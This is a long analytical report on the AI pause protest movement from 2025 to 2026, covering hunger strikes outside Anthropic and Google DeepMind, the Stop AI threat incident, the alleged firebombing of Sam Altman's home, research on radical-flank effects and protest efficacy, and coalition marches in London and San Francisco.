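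Rogers answered the charge that the public can't understand, but Leicht's main worry was that people care about other things. Drawing on experience of handing out leaflets, a PauseAI volunteer who runs the group's welcome meetings predicted that between a quarter and a half of passers-by would be open to the argument about extinction. Most of the rest would not object to it, but would pay far more attention to unemployment, military uses or faked videos. These are one campaigner's impressions, but they suggest that Rogers is right about what the public can understand and Leicht is right about what it cares about. The following spring, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base might nevertheless be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

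Elmore's protests in San Francisco had drawn between 25 and 40 people each time, with little sign of growth. She told critics on LessWrong that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. One critic remembered protests over an American internet bill and a German railway station that had been large almost from the start, and thought that press coverage and online discussion mattered more than years of small gatherings. Elmore repeated her view that such crowds nearly always rely on earlier organising. Another participant noted that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident led to mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong environmental movement, and to almost none in many other countries. A hunger strike was another way to seek attention, and it needs only one person.

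### The strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, aged 45, put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and stopped eating. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had helped found Stop AI, but UnHerd reports that he left in August after internal disputes, so this was his own protest. He had also fasted for two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

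The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his three demands. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and to have its head, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. He told Futurism that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

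Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, according to the magazine Dazed. He had once attended a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it. He told Transformer that pressure comes from "coming every day, by actually being annoying". His demand was narrower than Reichstadter's. He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him two days later. There was also a hunger strike in India.

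In a video call between the two cities, Reichstadter advised Sheremet on vitamins and told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

| Striker | Place | Began | End of the fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September | After 30 days |
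| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | After about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 7 September | Still fasting on 13 September; he had planned on one to three weeks |

Press reports give different lengths for the hunger strikes because they appeared on different days and sometimes treated three fasts as one. The San Francisco Standard reported two weeks while Reichstadter was still fasting. Mox, whose team later made a film with Trazzi, advertised a protest by all three men that lasted more than 30 days, but only Reichstadter fasted for about that long.

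Accounts of the companies' response also conflict. UnHerd says neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, while Mox says the protest forced a public response from DeepMind. Both could be true if DeepMind answered journalists but not the strikers. Reichstadter had vowed to continue until Amodei met him, but he stopped without a meeting. In his closing statement, he accused the companies of a "malignant conspiracy" under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments". Trazzi did not get the promise he sought from DeepMind during his fast, and in March 2026 his new group, Stop the AI Race, was still marching to ask company leaders for it.

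### The quarrel over the strikes

Many people in the research community admired the strikers' courage but wanted them to end the strike. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a hunger strike can work either by forcing someone to give in or by winning public attention. The critic thought that Anthropic clearly would not give in and that hardly anyone would notice except people who already agreed. The critic also reported the forum's post about the strike to the moderators, fearing that others would copy the strikers.

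A LessWrong member who spoke to Trazzi before he started put the first objection more sharply, arguing that DeepMind could safely ignore Trazzi if he wasn't willing to die. If he did die, the member said, DeepMind should still ignore him, and the world would lose someone who could have done more good alive. Trazzi, whose fast was inspired by Reichstadter's, answered that his own might lead others to join. He hoped it would, though the critic on the other forum had feared this, and it did lead Sheremet to join him.

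Mikhail Samin, another critic, thought a hunger strike works only when the public already considers the demand just and will blame the person who refuses it. He argued that most people had never heard the case for stopping AI, and that a hunger strike does not explain it. Samin also found Trazzi's demand empty. The other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the American government made them, so DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He thought it would be better to ask Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. A defender replied that the demand was clever for this very reason, because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by accepting it and the campaign would gain a major publicity win.

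The strikers' defenders relied heavily on the argument that the strikes would influence employees. Trazzi argued that Anthropic was a good target because many of its staff already cared about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would start arguments among them. He also argued that Amodei, who had often spoken about the dangers of AI, would look inconsistent if he ignored someone who took them seriously. Trazzi therefore thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting at Anthropic than he would have been at OpenAI. One forum user became more favourable to the London strike after learning that Trazzi had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees. Samin pointed out that some people at DeepMind were already more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and asked what they would do differently because of the strike.

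The critics were right about coercion but wrong to expect that only the research community would notice, since Business Insider, The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde all covered the strikes. No poll measured whether the coverage changed anyone's mind. A forum member who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests was about 90 per cent confident that such protests work, but did not think the finding applied to hunger strikes.

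Trazzi had promised Samin that they could look back together at the end of the year. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) presented a 22-minute film as his answer and said that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. There is no sign that their support changed a decision at the company, so Samin's question remains open. The strikes did more for the movement. Trazzi went on to lead marches, at least one of them several times the size of Elmore's early protests, and activists held another hunger strike that November.

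### The book and the superintelligence statement

Reichstadter was in his third week without food when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, written for general readers, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Leicht had taken the title as an early sign of how crude a popular movement's message would be. But one LessWrong reader noticed that the book treats the arrival date of dangerous AI as hard to predict and unimportant to the argument. The reader preferred this approach to Yudkowsky's insults about other people's forecasts on the forum. In this case at least, Yudkowsky was more careful with the general public than with the experts, the opposite of what Shlegeris's argument would suggest.

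In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This was a better demand than the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter. It specified which systems must stop and what would have to happen before work resumed, which the slogan "Pause AI" does not. It did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Bannon, which showed that people with very little else in common could support one demand.

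There is less evidence that the book or the statement turned researchers into campaigners. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yudkowsky had been warning the public for years. Russell kept up the pressure afterwards, saying in February 2026, as UnHerd reports, that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Soares made the clearest move towards the public that autumn, by writing and promoting the book. Trazzi also moved from research to campaigning, but he began his fast before the book came out.

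Others chose different work. Shlegeris continued to develop safeguards for the companies, partly, he said, because it suited his skills. Leicht had advised policy organisations in advance not to take advantage of any interest the book created. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November. None of the three thought the danger was imaginary, and Shlegeris had called campaigning promising.

The book's supporters asked readers to pledge to join a march on Washington, and the number of pledges gives a rough idea of how many people the book moved to act. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum found that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged. The writer knew that more people than that worked in AI safety and told the rest to sign up. Some of them live far from Washington and others share Leicht's doubts about marches, so the number doesn't measure how many people agreed with the book but didn't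 pledge.

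## November 2025 to April 2026: violent incidents, and whether a radical wing helps or harms a movement

While the book's supporters were signing up for a peaceful march, Stop AI was divided over whether peaceful methods were enough. The group had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. At the end of October 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder, favoured.

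### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 16 November the organisers argued about the wording of their messages for a demonstration. In Hall's account, which no court has tested, Kirchner later demanded the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner was sorry the next morning but said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

Stop AI expelled Kirchner and told the police it was worried about him. On Friday 21 November, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, and they also warned the AI companies. WIRED reported that just before 11 that morning, someone called 911 about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left. It wrote that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", though a senior member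 of its security team added that there was no sign of an active threat.

Accounts conflict on how far Kirchner had gone. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. A police radio recording included a claim that he might have bought weapons, but Stop AI said it had not believed he had a weapon or could get one. Transformer reported that Kirchner had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI's statement said only that the member had refused him money and was afraid of what he might buy with it.

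A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed a court hearing that same Friday about the blockade of OpenAI's doors, not because of the alleged threat. In July 2026, Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, said that still nobody knew where he was.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and said it had never worked with Stop AI, though it acknowledged organising one legal protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. It said that, to keep its own protests lawful and nonviolent, organisers turn away signs with images such as blood, and one volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the pavement. Stop AI also condemned Kirchner's actions, but ended its statement with a message to him that closed "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this badly out of place on a day when hundreds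 of people feared that Kirchner might attack them.

### The attack on Altman's home

The second incident led to criminal charges. Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outer gate and injured nobody. They say that less than an hour later he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there.

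The US Attorney's Office for Northern California alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a Texas man had travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of a major AI company. Police say they found kerosene, a lighter and a document with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. According to court filings quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco*, the document contains the phrase "our impending extinction" and the claim that someone who calls on others to kill must lead by example.

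California charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. If convicted, he could face 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) called the unregistered firearm a gun, but American law counts a firebomb as a firearm.

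He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. After the hearing, his public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). She had earlier called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman who had telephoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The request is very weak evidence that she did.

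On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not asking for this at the time. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. At that point no court had ruled on the charges or on his state of mind.

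Within days of the arrest, reporters found that Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI said he had never had a role in the group. He had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025, four months before the attack, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* makes the connection sound older than it was by describing him as active on the server two years earlier.

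Stop AI said he had also joined its forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, had been warning about this for more than a year. After Kirchner disappeared, she argued in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that people who believe the world is about to end will see almost any sacrifice as small. A young, anxious follower may then conclude that violence is justified, even if every leader he listens to rejects it. After the attack on Altman's home,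 she asked Goldman how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility.

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence comes from Stop AI's founders. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with a caution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Kirchner told a podcast the following month that a criminal record doesn't matter to people who will soon be dead. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcast's host, John Sherman, as its director of public engagement in 2025, but quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk. Sherman later publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent.

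These remarks go well beyond forecasting that AI may cause extinction, a warning that listeners can respond to by voting, marching or doing research. Reichstadter's claim that OpenAI's staff "want to see you dead" accuses particular people of wanting to kill, which comes close to a case for self-defence. Campaigners can drop that accusation and still warn of extinction. They cannot reasonably stop giving that warning if they think it is true, and neither can most of the research community. Altman himself once said that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", which Stop AI's organiser Wynd Kaufmyn cited as a reason for blockading his company.

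Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy but wrong to equate groups that want regulation with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, and he recommended talking to anti-AI groups. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders after the split, said organising mattered all the more after the attack because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

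The two cases offer little support for her. Kirchner had helped start a nonviolent group and, by Hall's account, lost faith in nonviolence while a member. Moreno-Gama had found two such groups online. But people who were tempted by violence and joined a march instead do not make the news, so nobody can count them. The same problem affects Weiss-Blatt's argument, because a great many people have heard warnings about extinction and hardly any have attacked anyone.

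Organisation clearly helped in one way, because Kirchner had colleagues who could intervene, and a person who turns to violence alone does not. Hall and his colleagues noticed that Kirchner had changed, refused him money, threw him out, and warned the police and the companies. PauseAI had less chance of noticing anything about Moreno-Gama, because its server was open to the public and he never became a volunteer.

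Other people carried out attacks for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the same month as the firebombing, an unknown gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note with the words "no data centers". If fear and anger about AI are spreading for several reasons, people who worry about extinction would remove only some of the motives for violence by staying silent.

Leicht had predicted that opponents would use the misdeeds of protesters to discredit respectable research groups. The attack partly confirmed this. Elmore, who was travelling to a lawful demonstration in Washington when it happened, had to answer questions about a man she had never dealt with. But suspicion fell mainly on the protest groups, not on the research community. Goldman's article introduced Pause AI and Stop AI as two groups with similar names and explained only later how much they disagree.

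Outsiders also have difficulty telling who belongs to which group. Stop AI said in April that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Yet a Stop AI press release from November 2025 listed Reichstadter among its defendants, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) described him as still affiliated with the group when he spoke at its press conference.

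### Three ways a radical wing can matter

The radical flank effect can help a movement's moderates in two ways. First, radicals can make moderates seem more reasonable by contrast. For example, a politician who has just seen people chained to a door may find a group that only wants a meeting more reasonable. Second, radicals can get more people thinking about an issue, and some of those people then look for a group they can support.

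The harm comes from guilt by association. If people can't tell the groups apart, or believe that the moderates secretly approve of the radicals, they blame every group for what one of them does. All of these effects can happen at once, to different people, so researchers have to measure whether the net effect helps or hurts the movement.

Researchers developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines tracked the income of civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donations to the moderate ones rose as radical groups became prominent. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the groups they preferred to deal with. However, the moderates were also winning major laws in those years, and that success may have attracted donations too.

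### Experiments and surveys

Experiments can separate the effect of contrast from everything else that happens around a real protest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, described in the same words each time, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical tactics, such as destroying property, or radical demands.

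Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because they saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Nothing about the moderate group itself had changed. Radical demands did not have this effect. This suggests that PauseAI might gain support from Stop AI's blockades but not from its more extreme demands, such as its past proposal of life imprisonment for people who exceeded a computing limit of 10^25 operations per second.

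Radical tactics may help a moderate organisation and still harm its cause. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on actions such as blocking motorways and vandalising property. Participants liked a movement less when it used such tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its goals. The two papers are compatible, because a blockade could lead someone to prefer PauseAI to Stop AI and also to support a pause less.

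Real protests are a harder test than experiments, in which participants read a few paragraphs about unfamiliar groups and no opponent tells them that the groups are all the same. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries above London's orbital motorway and stopped traffic on several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek and others, 2024) uses surveys of 1,415 people, representative of the British public, who answered before and after the campaign.

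People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Its support overall rose by between two and three percentage points, from about half of the sample. If two separate samples of that size had answered, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of this kind, since the margin of error on the difference would be about

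1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,415) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

Asking the same people twice removes much of that noise, and the link with awareness makes it more likely that the effect is real. But the study had no comparison group of people the protests had not reached, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news during the same weeks. The researchers included Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab and Simpson, who also worked on the earlier experiments, so the two main studies suggesting that a radical wing helps are not entirely independent.

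Violence gives worse results. *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza, 2019) uses a survey about 15-M, the Spanish anti-austerity movement, that was under way when street violence broke out in Barcelona. It compares people who answered just before the violence with people who answered just after. Support for the movement was about 12 points lower in the second group. Committed supporters hardly changed their minds, and the loss came mostly from people outside the core. Such a loss would hurt a small movement that needs to recruit outsiders more than an established one.

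In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined the outcomes of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government or win independence. Campaigns were no more likely to succeed when an armed group was fighting for the same goal. They also tended to have lower public participation, which was associated with failure. Campaigns against dictators differ from campaigns for regulation in many ways, but fear can keep supporters at home in both.

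### What rain shows about protest

It is hard to tell from election results whether protests work, because places with big protests were probably sympathetic already. Some economists address this by using rain, which keeps people at home and falls on sympathetic and hostile towns alike. If towns that were dry on the day of a rally later vote differently from otherwise similar towns where it rained, the size of the rally may be the reason.

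Suppose, with invented numbers, that rain cuts the average rally from 1,000 people to 600, and that the party the marchers favour later gets 800 more votes in the dry towns. Each additional marcher was then worth

800 ÷ 400 = 2 votes.

Madestam and others (2013) applied this method in *Do Political Protests Matter?* to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, more people came, the local movement grew stronger and the Republicans won more votes in 2010. Each additional protester brought the Republicans well over one extra vote, and members of Congress from those districts voted more conservatively.

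Another study is closer to the situation of AI campaigners because its issue was still fairly new to politics. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy, in *Every Day Is Earth Day* (2023), compared places with good and bad weather on 22 April 1970, the first Earth Day. Ten to twenty years later, people in places where the weather had been bad were less supportive of protecting the environment. But about 20 million Americans took part that day, often through their schools, so the study can't show what a few dozen people outside an office would have achieved.

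Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. These protests did most to move press coverage and public opinion towards civil rights when the police or local whites attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians focused on crime and disorder instead. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

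A later riot seems to have had the opposite effect to the one Wasow found, although his finding is often treated as conclusive. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared votes on public spending in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot. Both Black and white voters near the violence became more willing to pay for public schools. One difference is that Wasow studied a national election, while they studied votes on local services. Neither case has much in common with one man throwing a firebomb at a house.

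Jonathan Mellon raised a more general problem in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, a critical review of studies that use the weather in this way. The method assumes that rain affects later votes only through the size of the protest. Mellon found nearly 200 other variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might also affect the result. In the invented example, if rain had reduced the party's vote by 200 in some other way, the true figure would be 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5 votes per marcher. The objection is less serious when the rain falls on a single day and the vote comes many months later, as it did for the Tea Party.

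### The campaign against genetically modified food

The European campaign against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s is a fairly close precedent for what pause campaigners want. Activists demanded a halt to a new technology that powerful companies were selling, the American government supported and few people understood. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Charlie Harrison examined the campaign in *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023), written for the Effective Altruism Forum.

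The movement against genetically modified crops had a radical wing. In July 1999 Greenpeace volunteers cut down part of a trial crop of genetically modified maize in Norfolk, and a year later a jury acquitted 28 of them of criminal damage. Meanwhile, lawful groups wrote to supermarkets, several of which removed genetically modified ingredients from their own products. It is impossible to say how much the crop-cutting contributed to this, because the peaceful campaign, the press and politicians were all active at the same time.

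The campaigners also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. The British government had admitted in 1996 that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, so shoppers already distrusted official promises about food, and they could easily refuse to buy modified products. Companies also needed permission to sell a new crop, so governments could stop them by withholding it. AI companies can usually train a model without permission, so a pause needs new laws. Europe also acted alone, while American farmers went on planting modified crops. A halt to AI development that left the leading country free to continue would do little about the risk of extinction.

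A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that Europe's delay in approving genetically modified crops had broken trade rules, and scientific reviews have generally found the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. People like Rudolf, the forum commenter who preferred RAND's sober analysts, therefore see the case as proof that a movement can win and still be mistaken.

### How far the findings apply to AI

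None of these studies involved AI. The differences between AI safety and the movements studied matter most for the contrast effect, which requires people to know both the radical and the moderate group and to see them as separate.

| | Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, 2022 | Stop AI and PauseAI, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge of the issue | Nearly everyone had heard of climate change | Many people worried about AI, but often for reasons other than extinction |
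| The moderate group | Decades old, with the support of about half of those surveyed | Founded in 2023, with small protests |
| The names | Different | Similar enough for the press to explain them together |
| What drew attention to the radicals | A nonviolent campaign that the group had planned | An alleged threat by a founder; then an alleged attack by someone outside the group |

On each of these points, guilt by association looks more likely for AI than it was for the climate. Experts on protest seem similarly cautious. In a 2023 Social Change Lab survey of 120 academics, about seven in ten thought disruptive tactics could help a cause that was already well known and well supported, while only about three in ten thought so for a cause that was well known but unpopular. A pause does well in polls, but voters who have hardly thought about it may drop their support more easily than voters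 who have cared about the climate for years.

The evidence that peaceful marches work is better than the evidence that blockades do, but it comes mostly from protests far larger than PauseAI's. Nobody knows whether the effect shrinks in proportion to the crowd or disappears below a certain size.

Stop AI has hoped to gain attention through peaceful lawbreaking, with limited success so far. In 2026 Kaufmyn stood trial in San Francisco for blockading OpenAI in February 2025. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defence that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Before the trial, about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. The group had received far more coverage when Kirchner disappeared.

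Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI, although Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail in December on suspicion of breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn's sentence at least put a peaceful protester in the news. But in Wasow's study, the public was moved by seeing other people attack peaceful marchers, and a week in jail after an ordinary trial is unlikely to shock many people in the same way.

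## February to July 2026: marches with wider anti-AI groups, and PauseAI's case for a mass movement

Most campaigners stayed within the law in 2026, and their marches grew. On 28 February, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. They wanted it to become a popular movement.

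The group wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Organisers usually pick ordinary people by lot and pay them to question experts and agree on a policy. One LessWrong reader thought binding assemblies on AI would probably be a disaster, given how wrong much of the public had been about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that members study the subject in depth before they decide, and that this seems to produce reasonable policies.

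### What the marchers wanted and how many came

The London coalition's statement urged the British government to hold binding assemblies and called for a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). On its event page, PauseAI also asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, on condition that all the others stopped too and independent auditors checked both companies and countries.

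Demis Hassabis had already come close to making this promise. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports that when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January, he answered "I think so". Trazzi had gone on hunger strike four months earlier to demand much the same promise. One London marcher wished Hassabis had sounded more committed.

Estimates of the crowd vary widely. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers, and Transformer put the peak at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including people who came only for the discussion afterwards. A media volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). That figure is almost certainly wrong, since the organisers had an incentive to count generously and still claimed far fewer.

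Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK says attendance at his group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Whether the London march supports this depends on how many of the 300 marchers came with PauseAI. Miller thought PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150. Another participant estimated from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI, which would make it 75. If PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew 40 people (reports say "a few dozen"), its turnout had doubled every four months on Miller's estimate and every nine on the other, so seven is a reasonable middle figure. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in February would grow to about 730 by November. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" at the November march, which is consistent with either that growth or no growth.

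In March, Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, held its first San Francisco march. Protesters walked from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's, asking each company to commit to pausing if the others did. Futurism reported a turnout of nearly 200, the same figure Trazzi gave. One of the speakers put it closer to 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*.

Reports named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) among the participants in March. MIRI already wanted a halt, so its presence doesn't show that protest was persuading doubtful researchers. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, came from his son's birthday party to speak about the possibility that his children had no future.

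The group marched again on 11 July, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Photos*, for the local news site Mission Local, Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" of marchers. Trazzi now also wanted an international agreement, covering China, that would leave existing systems in use and stop companies from training more capable ones. Researchers who had been making AI more powerful would move to narrower applications or to safety. The writer Robin Sloan took a similar position in writing about the march. He did not want to outlaw language models, but thought decisions about them should take years and involve whole countries.

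| March | Estimated turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| London, 28 February | 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
| London, 28 February | "Thousands" | Extinction Rebellion UK |
| San Francisco, March | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle | Hindustan Times |
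| San Francisco, 11 July | About 400 | Financial Express |
| San Francisco, 11 July | "Hundreds" | Hunter |

The speaker at the March protest noticed that most of the crowd thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone but had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's protests. He guessed that the timing and the new name had helped bring them in. Despite all the leaflets, almost everyone seemed to have come because they knew someone else who was going.

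Research on earlier movements suggests that this is normal. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI cite a study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. PauseAI therefore wants each organiser to train others, who then recruit among their own friends. But a group that recruits through friends will keep finding people like its existing members unless it makes friends in other circles, where a partner such as Pull the Plug already has them.

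### The price of a bigger crowd

Each group in a coalition gets a larger crowd than it could gather alone, but its members also add weight to demands they may not share. Lurken told Transformer that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both had good points and needed each other. Fournes, who leads PauseAI, told the London crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

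Their reasons varied. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours sewing a flag about it. A musician wanted a licence for legitimate uses of AI. Outside Meta, the host asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children. One speaker, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

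Marchers also often brought up the water that data centres use for cooling. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against data centres that weekend, supported the march. A LessWrong member who fears extinction and joined the march called the worry about water "dumb". The disagreement is partly about scale. Data centres use a small share of a country's water, but a large data centre can strain the supply in a dry district.

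The harder problem for a coalition is that the two complaints have different remedies. A company could satisfy the neighbours by no longer using drinking water for cooling, and go on training the systems that PauseAI fears. A pause would leave existing models running in data centres that still need water. But the two groups can oppose the same new data centre, since blocking it would save water and limit the computing power available for the next model.

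People on both sides of the coalition were dissatisfied. The LessWrong member, who was at a protest for the first time, liked walking with people who did not want humanity to kill itself, but felt that most of the speeches amounted to "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". They might join PauseAI again, but probably not alongside a group they disliked. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by a marcher worried about the harms of AI today, makes the opposite complaint. This marcher heard too much "doomer" talk, which made the technology sound more impressive than it was, and had a low opinion of PauseAI, but was encouraged to see the different strands together. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the mixture had done the group little harm and had brought more people.

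Accounts of the discussion after the march also conflict. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because they were concerned about present harms came to demand a pause of their own accord. The LessWrong member described about a dozen tables, each with a facilitator. At one table, three of the six people were mainly worried about extinction. Another table could agree only that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary listed extinction first among many concerns. This account makes it doubtful that the whole room agreed on a pause, though some tables may well have.

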